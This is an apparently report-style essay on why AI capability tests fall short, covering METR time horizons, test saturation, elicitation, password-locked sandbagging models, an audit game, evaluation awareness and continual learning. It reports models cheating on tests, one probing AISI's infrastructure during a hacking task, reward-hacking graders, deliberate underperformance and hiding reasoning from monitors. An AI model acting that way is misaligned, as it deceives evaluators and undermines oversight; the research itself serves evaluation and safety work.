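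p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model should complete 40% of 24-hour tasks and 70% of three-hour tasks, but its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks that take people about 1.2 hours or less.

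A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and models usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

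### When a model passes nearly everything

The curve can show where success drops to 50% only if the model fails some tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are ten 20-hour tasks, a model tries each once and passes them all, and β is 2. A model with a horizon of 20 hours would pass all ten only once in 1,024 runs. One with a horizon of 100 hours would pass all ten 68% of the time, and one with a horizon of 1,000 hours almost always would. By the 95% standard used for the rule of three, the tester can rule out any horizon below about 34 hours but can't tell 100 hours from 1,000, so the result is only a lower bound.

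In January 2026, METR expanded its test suite to try to keep ahead of AI systems' abilities. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the larger suite, which has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The extra tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the plausible range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the other 26.

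Three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6. The range for the model's horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours, although no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. METR gets these ranges by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and results and refitting the curve to each sample. When a model fails only a few long tasks, a sample that leaves some of them out gives a far longer horizon.

In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked why METR had added so few tasks and argued that it needed tasks of 16 hours to five days.

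### Disputes over the figures

A saturated suite also makes the result depend more on how the analyst fits the curve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When an analysis published by METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower and stretch it out at the far end. METR (2026) also acknowledges, in a note on the method's limitations, that improving on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

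Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in task length also affect the horizons. About 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the estimates made without timing anyone were within a factor of four. METR is most likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the analyst couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Nearly all of these changes stay inside the published ranges, and the analyst thought the choice of tasks added more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

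Outside critics disagree even about the direction of the error:

- *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones pull the horizon down more than the easy ones push it up.
- ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28–47%.
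- *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than people are. People often fail long tasks too, and by this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

The trend depends on the tasks too, though less than the individual figures do. When METR changed its task suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler points out that if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong.

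These errors are large for anyone who needs to know what a model can do now, but they make little difference to whether tests will run out. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor-of-two error moves the date when tests run out by only 3.6 months.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues let METR measure horizons of about a working week. They came more than six months after the notice about the 16-hour ceiling. At the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would have more than tripled in that time.

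The update also tried to answer a long-standing complaint about the tasks. A computer marks every task in the original suite, so each needs a result that a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this makes the tasks very unrealistic, because real work often calls for value judgments and involves other people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

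Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that need judgment and are relevant to AI research. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations and also did poorly. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. Naam adds that the length of real research tasks at OpenAI that its models could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

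One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so models improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to turn into tests. The tests that developers can build quickly would then saturate first. Progress on judgment may be slower, but testers know less about it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

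### FrontierMath and hacking tests

Mathematics tests have saturated even faster. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and had solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated after 14 months. Its useful life was shorter, because scores are most informative between 10% and 90%, and the best score started below that range and ended above it.

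In mathematics, testers can use unsolved problems, because a proof checker can verify a proof without an answer key. But a failure is hard to interpret, since the problem might be slightly too hard for the model or impossible for anyone.

Hacking tests can go out of date in a single generation of models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot's previous model scored 33% on a hacking test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 90.5%, which fell to 81% when Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training.

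A saturated hacking test is still useful to a developer who only needs to know whether a model has passed a danger threshold. A score of 90% shows that the model has the skills the test measures, which may be enough to require safeguards. But the developer can't tell from the score whether those safeguards are strong enough, because it doesn't show how much more the model could do.

### Why hard tests take so long to build

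The most obvious cost is paying people to do the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and easily cost over $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. By comparison, the roughly $100,000 cost of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shocked many academics in 2024.

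The cost rises with the length of the tasks, and so does the wait. This table extends the estimate to longer tasks, assuming the same pay, a 40-hour week and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months:

| Task length | Cost of two human times for each of 50 tasks | Time for one person to do one task | Growth in the horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | $1 million | 4 days | 4% |
| 160 hours | $5 million | 4 weeks | 19% |
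| 640 hours | $20 million | 16 weeks | about 100% |

A developer with billions in revenue could afford $20 million, but it would still have to wait for people to finish the tasks. Different people can do different tasks at the same time, but hiring more people doesn't make any one task go faster, because METR deliberately chooses tasks that can't easily be split into independent parts. If the best models can now do 40-hour tasks and the trend continues, they will reach 640 hours in about 14 months. Timing a person on a task that long would take a full doubling period.

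METR can avoid the wait by estimating how long a task would take, as it did for most of its long tasks in January. The estimates are less accurate than measured times, and there are fewer measured times to check them against for longer tasks.

Tasks also need repairs. When METR enlarged its suite, it removed 15 old tasks and changed 53. Some had confusing descriptions or scoring mistakes. Others were easy to "reward-hack", meaning that a model could pass without doing the task, perhaps by tampering with the program that marks its work. For tasks a computer can't mark, such as designing an evaluation, METR needs experts to read and score each answer.

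A task is much less useful once its answer is public, because a model may have trained on it. About 85% of METR's tasks are private. Without the public ones, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from almost 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because it did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. The example mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result, but also why testers worry about leaks. To keep its tasks private when testing an open-weight model, METR has to find a hosting company that won't keep any data.

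Running the tests is quick by comparison. METR runs six attempts at each task, or roughly 1,000 in all. That should take a day, but equipment breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people have to review any attempt that looks like cheating. METR must also check that the model had enough computing time, which becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't have the staff to cover every model. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

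Two weeks is short enough to track the trend, since the horizon grows by only about 9% in that time. But some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they get only days, so they can run only a quick selection of tasks, as METR did with Mythos 5. Such a selection is least informative when the model passes most of it.

Some outsiders have gained better access, even as the time for testing has shrunk. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with private information about how the companies used them. Information about use can partly make up for missing tests. If a company's own staff can't get a model to finish a three-week project, an evaluator has some evidence of the model's limits without having to write a three-week task. But the evaluator relies on the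 company to provide the information and allow its publication.

### The pace at Anthropic

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that test-builders will have even less time. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the 1.9-fold increase on one measure, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

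Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this implies about the company's researchers. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Ability depends on both the amount of computing and the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms alone account for the doubling in speed, they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, so Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
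2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must multiply the researchers' work by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and the second step depends especially heavily on its assumption. If experiments mattered more than researchers' work, AI would have had to speed up the researchers even more.

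Test-builders can use the same AI to write code, set up test environments and look for scoring mistakes, but it cannot shorten the time a person needs to do a 160-hour task unaided, which is one of the slowest parts of building a test. Meanwhile, if Cotra is roughly right, AI is speeding up a large part of the work that produces new models.

METR's main published measure of the speed-up is built from benchmarks, so it may exaggerate progress on work that needs judgment. Outsiders have little else to rely on because Anthropic redacted most of the stronger evidence, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

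### Whether AI can write the tests

In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR researchers, who do this work themselves, scored the designs. They did not consider any of them useful. This was a fairly direct test of whether better models can write better tests, which would let test-building speed up along with everything else.

This is good evidence that METR could not hand the work over to the models, but it is harder to tell how far the models fell short. Most people's first ideas for evaluations are probably not very useful either, so the result would be more informative if METR's own staff had also written designs from the same instructions, and the scorers had not known who wrote each one. The researchers also scored the designs without building the tests. Building some of them and checking whether they separated strong models from weak ones would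 be more conclusive.

Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR described the designs produced by newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work requiring judgment, so "borderline" doesn't mean they passed. But another year of similar progress could produce models that design useful evaluations.

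AI can also help without designing a whole test, because some problems are much easier to make than to solve. A program can multiply two large prime numbers instantly and give a model the product to factor. A model can hide a bug in a large piece of software for another model to find. In both cases, the system that makes the problem already has the answer, so a fairly weak system can write tests for a much stronger one.

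This works for tasks with checkable answers, which already have the most tests. Nobody knows how to hide a good research direction among bad ones and be sure which is which. Using AI to mark such answers doesn't yet solve this, since METR's models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A developer who uses a model to write tests for its successor also has to trust that model. The model and its successor may share blind spots, just as the networks that DeepXplore compared could. Human experts have blind spots too, but theirs are less likely to match the successor's.

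## When a test shows less than the system can do

Even a hard test can underestimate a model. A model that breaks into a computer during a hacking test has shown that it can, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack the skill. It may have had a bad prompt, a broken tool or too little time, or it may have held back on purpose. Yampolskiy worries that testers won't know what to ask, but these problems can mislead them even when they ask the right question.

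Even a success needs checking, because models sometimes cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests. In one hacking test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. If the attempt had worked, the pass would have been good evidence of a different skill, but no evidence of the one AISI meant to test.

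### Bringing out an ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers in the test, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it give good answers. A prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the capability. By this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since an untried prompt may always work better.

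The gap can have odd causes. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. Elicitation is the work of closing the gap, and testers usually go through something like these steps:

1. Check that the tools work and that the model understands the format of the task.
2. Try several prompts, including some with solved examples.
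3. Add tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and software that lets the model plan and check its work.
4. Allow longer reasoning and more attempts.
5. Fine-tune a copy of the model so that it refuses less, or train it on good answers to similar tasks.
6. Read the failed attempts, fix whatever stopped the model, and test again.

A test can understate a model's ability by allowing too few attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but the 64% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can try 20 times unnoticed.

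Fine-tuning can help even with very little data. In AISI experiments from 2025, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a single correct answer to a reasoning test, and its score on part of that test rose by 10 percentage points. Training on a single answer to a programming test raised the reasoning score by the same amount. Nobody had hidden any abilities in this model, but its original score still understated what it could do.

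### Abilities locked behind a password

When testers fail to bring out an ability, they usually can't tell whether it was there. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In one case, a coding model with seven billion parameters imitated the poor programs of a model with one billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could also test the model with the password.

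They tried this on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. When the model had to write a long answer, training it on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

Training on one program can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. Training only had to change which of two behaviours the model showed. This also helps explain why the effect spread. Examples from one branch of mathematics unlocked the model's ability in the others, and examples from either mathematics or programming helped with both. The effect spread fairly well even when each subject had its own password, although results for multiple-choice questions varied by subject.

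The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When a mediocre model wrote the examples, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own real ability, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills after fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude.

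Good examples will be hardest to find for the abilities that matter most, because nobody can demonstrate a skill that no human or earlier model has. Testers can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a good answer. In one method, researchers had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best attempts, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it almost never produced a correct solution to learn from. Sun and colleagues had the same problem with their programming puzzles until they gave partial credit.

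A password is also a crude way to hide something. An ability hidden for some other reason may depend on the context in more complicated ways and be harder to unlock. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, though they all unlocked eventually.

### The audit game

Recovering an ability is easier than finding out whether a model was hiding one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise with two teams at AISI and its partner organisations. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to say which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. Two models were password-locked and three were honest, though the red team gave some of the honest ones strange habits to lead the blue team to make false accusations.

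The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which it could study the models but not train them. It read their answers, partly with AI assistance, and tried 16 different instructions, including Bible verses. In the second phase it had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. These were its stated probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
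|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team's probabilities are probably exaggerated, since the rules rewarded it for giving a sandbagger at least 90% and an honest model at most 50%. Even so, it got only one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

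The blue team's most instructive mistake was with Yew, which was the honest model they had for comparison with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so its ordinary errors looked deliberate. An AI assistant made a similar mistake with Baobab, whose score of 49.9% on a science test seemed suspiciously close to half.

Changing the instructions didn't help much either. Honest models sometimes improved as much as the sandbaggers did, even when the added text had nothing to do with the task. A method that examined the models' internal activity pointed to Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust the result enough to rely on it.

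Training on one correct answer worked far better. It raised Cedar's scores above the level the password unlocked, with larger gains on the tests where Cedar had been hiding more. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the hacking test, so it didn't detect that Oak was hiding ability. The researchers later found that this training would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The blue team would therefore have caught Oak but might have overestimated how much it was hiding.

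Because Cedar underperformed broadly, training it on one test usually improved its scores on the others. This did not work for Oak, which was hiding only one skill, so its examples had to come from the right task. Greenblatt and colleagues had likewise found that examples from outside the locked subjects were not very effective. A tester who has no good example of the dangerous task therefore can't count on examples of safer tasks. Training Cedar and Oak to refuse less did not help with either.

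A gain after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab improved by 10 points on the science test, and most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game. Few tasks can be learned fully from a single example, but this one could because the opponent always made the same replies, so the models could repeat the moves they had seen.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the task anyway. For measuring what a model can do, it doesn't matter much whether sandbagging or a bad prompt caused the low first score, as long as training brings the ability out. The cause does matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust the model. The experiment had only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, so it can't give a reliable success rate for either purpose. All the tests also had clear right answers, unlike many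 dangerous tasks.

### Recognising a test

A model can't sandbag selectively unless it can tell that someone is testing it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and they first measured it by counting how often models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn recalls an early experiment in which a model remarked in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases that it might be in a test. Signs of awareness were significantly stronger in OpenAI's later model o3, and some of the training meant to make o3 behave better at least doubled them.

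The figures are now much higher. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of how it behaves.

Models don't always write such thoughts down, as Anthropic acknowledges in its account of the earlier Mythos 5, so counting remarks can miss some of them. Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the rate by that measure as 43%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *What Anthropic's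 Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes Anthropic's figure for the older Mythos Preview, which privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts.

These percentages measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. A model that considers the possibility of a test in 96% of cases may dismiss that possibility in most of them, or behave no differently. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of testing changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

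OpenAI has measured the effect more directly. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would see if models behaved well only when watched. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about.

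Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false objective shifted them substantially in the other. The results therefore seem to have depended more on what a model inferred about the testers' aims than on whether it was told it was being tested.

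This could also affect capability tests, although the study included none. Suppose a hacking test requires a model to use a password it finds in a file. If the model thinks the testers are checking whether it respects other people's passwords, it may leave the password alone and fail. It would score below its ability without intending to mislead anyone.

One small experiment seems to point the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. But the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may well be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice calls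 the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

Awareness of being tested can distort tests of behaviour, at least. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that it has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits designed to provoke bad behaviour.

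### How much evidence there is of sandbagging

A sandbagging model has to recognise that it is being tested. It also needs a reason to score badly, because recognising a test could instead lead it to try harder, as most students do in an exam. Finally, it has to produce wrong answers that look like honest failures.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models can underperform when told to, but had no evidence yet that they attempt it spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Taylor and colleagues add that models have schemed in scenarios that researchers built to encourage it. None of this shows a model deliberately failing an ordinary capability test without being told or encouraged to. The more recent evidence of awareness is nearly all about conduct, such as cheating or ignoring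 a warning, and does little to show whether models hide skills.

The lack of evidence that models deliberately underperform on tests is only moderately reassuring. The blue team spent 160 hours looking for models that did this and still recommended one of them, Cedar, for release. But people had trained Cedar to underperform, so it did not have to reason about doing so. A model that came up with the idea itself might reveal it in its written reasoning.

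That safeguard is getting weaker. AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that account, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", but lists among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

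A developer could also cause underperformance by accident. Some methods for removing dangerous knowledge only hide it, so the model fails the test but the knowledge can come back. Similarly, a model trained to stop refusing may learn to give poor answers instead of refusing openly. Both can happen without the model having any plan, and each currently seems at least as likely as deliberate deception.

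### What a low score is worth

How much a failed test should reassure anyone depends on how often the test would miss the ability if it were there. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task. If the model fails, and a model without the ability would always fail, the remaining chance is

0.3m / (0.3m + 0.7)

where m is the probability that the test would miss the ability:

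| Chance that the test misses the ability | Chance that the model has it after failing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% |

A quick test with a standard prompt might be in the top row, where a failure is almost no evidence that the system can't do the task. Fine-tuning the system on good examples of the task could move the test towards the bottom row.

Testers can estimate m, the share of abilities they miss, by practising on password-locked models. A colleague hides an ability behind a password, and the testers try to recover it without the password, using the methods they would use in a real evaluation. It takes many trials to show that a team rarely misses an ability. By the rule of three, a team that recovers 20 hidden abilities out of 20 can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 15%. This limit applies only to abilities hidden in the same way, and abilities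 that arise naturally may be harder to bring out.

Other evidence can support the conclusion that a low score reflects a real lack of ability. If a model can't do the easier parts of a task even after fine-tuning, it probably can't do the whole task. For example, a model that fails to exploit a known security flaw even when given instructions is unlikely to find new flaws unaided. Information about everyday use helps too, though less for skills few people have a legitimate reason to use, such as making a pathogen.

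Comparisons with other models are useful but easy to misread. A strong model that does badly on one dangerous skill deserves a closer look, especially if it does well on everything related to it. The blue team's suspicion of Yew began with this kind of comparison, but the team was wrong about what Yew should have been able to do.

A low score is evidence only about what people can do with a model if their resources are no better than the testers'. Someone who reaches a model through a company's website can change the prompt and add tools. Anyone who can download its parameters can also fine-tune it, perhaps on far more data than the testers used. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that unlocking a model's hidden abilities doesn't measure what a large fine-tuning run or better tools could add, including tools that appear only after release. For an open-weight model, a low score without serious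 fine-tuning is weak evidence of safety, even if the model performed as well as it could on the test.

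## Testing after release, when the system keeps changing

A test result can go out of date even if the test was good and the model performed as well as it could at the time. People will find ways to improve the model's performance after the test, even if the developer leaves its parameters unchanged. Some products also change the parameters as customers use them.

### Step-by-step prompting

One of the largest early gains came from adding a single sentence to the prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, gave arithmetic problems to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI already offered to customers. When they asked for the answer straight away, the model solved 17.7% of a set called MultiArith. When they added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then asked for the answer, it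 solved 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

A careful tester could easily have missed this. Putting solved problems in the prompt was a common way to improve a score, but eight of them raised the MultiArith score only to 33.8%. When the eight examples also showed their reasoning, the score reached 93%. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automated search to find a longer version of the phrase that scored higher than the original, at 82%.

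The phrase did not help with everything. It made little difference to simple arithmetic, and the score on a common-sense test fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On another, StrategyQA, the apparent gain was mostly due to a bad original prompt. The score was 12.7% without the phrase and 54.8% with it, but changing only the words that asked for the final answer raised the first score to 54.3% with no reasoning.

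### Gains measured in training computation

It is hard to compare a gain of 60 points in arithmetic with a gain of five points in programming. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on one scale by asking how much extra training would have achieved the same thing:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. In one case, a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model picked the one most likely to be right. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter version that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 26.

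Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The researchers put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more people can afford those amounts than can afford to train a leading model. Some techniques also make each answer much more expensive, about 200 times in the mathematics example.

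The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, which researchers may have chosen to make their own techniques look good. A huge gain can also mean only that extra training barely helps with the task. One estimate, for example, was 1.2 million, in a set of results that they thought included implausibly high figures. They have little confidence in any single number but more in the general pattern.

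Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same measure to models trained to reason at length. On tests of science and mathematics, the central estimate was a tenfold gain, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times. Part of this gain came from extra training, which changes the parameters. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch attributes roughly half the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Because the two gains multiply, each would be about threefold. In the earlier example of a buffer, longer thinking alone would use up about 10 points.

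A newer experiment measured the effect of longer work directly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger token budgets, meaning limits on how much text a model can read and write in one attempt. They compared the results with those at the usual budgets for five tests:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
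|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The set-up was generous, because a model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and succeeded if any of them was right. In half the attempts, the model was also told whether each answer was correct. This feedback raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. But hackers get that kind of feedback anyway, because they can usually tell if a break-in has worked. On a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

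McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score at a range of budgets. A developer can use those scores to estimate how the model will perform when computing gets cheaper, without testing it again. This is becoming more useful because newer models generally reach higher scores with large budgets, so a test at a single small budget can miss more of what they can do.

### Systems that learn from their users

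The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that evaluation assumes a system won't change after testing. A developer trains a model, freezes its parameters, tests it and releases it, so users get the same model that the testers examined. With "continual learning", a system keeps learning while people use it, so it may come to differ from the version that was tested.

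The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses requests, most of them with good reason, so it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Nobody attacked CodeBot or meant to change it in these ways, but the report from its original tests no longer describes it accurately.

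This argument is sound, but the article goes too far in saying that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update. The arithmetic score of text-davinci-002 rose by 61 points without any change to the model's parameters.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three places where a system can keep what it learns:

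| Where the system keeps it | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | An ordinary ChatGPT session | Until the session ends |
| Stored notes or files | ChatGPT's memory, or skills that an agent has saved | Until someone deletes or replaces them |
| The parameters | Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor | Until further training changes them |

AI systems already commonly learn within a conversation and from stored notes. Learning that changes a model's parameters is more worrying, because a developer can delete a harmful note but has no reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from a network. Parameter changes can also undo earlier safety work. Developers normally add safety measures after training a model's abilities, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that these measures lose the advantage of coming last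 when the model keeps learning in use.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, wrote that no AI lab had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a good reason for companies to be cautious: if a model updated whenever users gave it feedback, bad actors could easily teach it to be racist.

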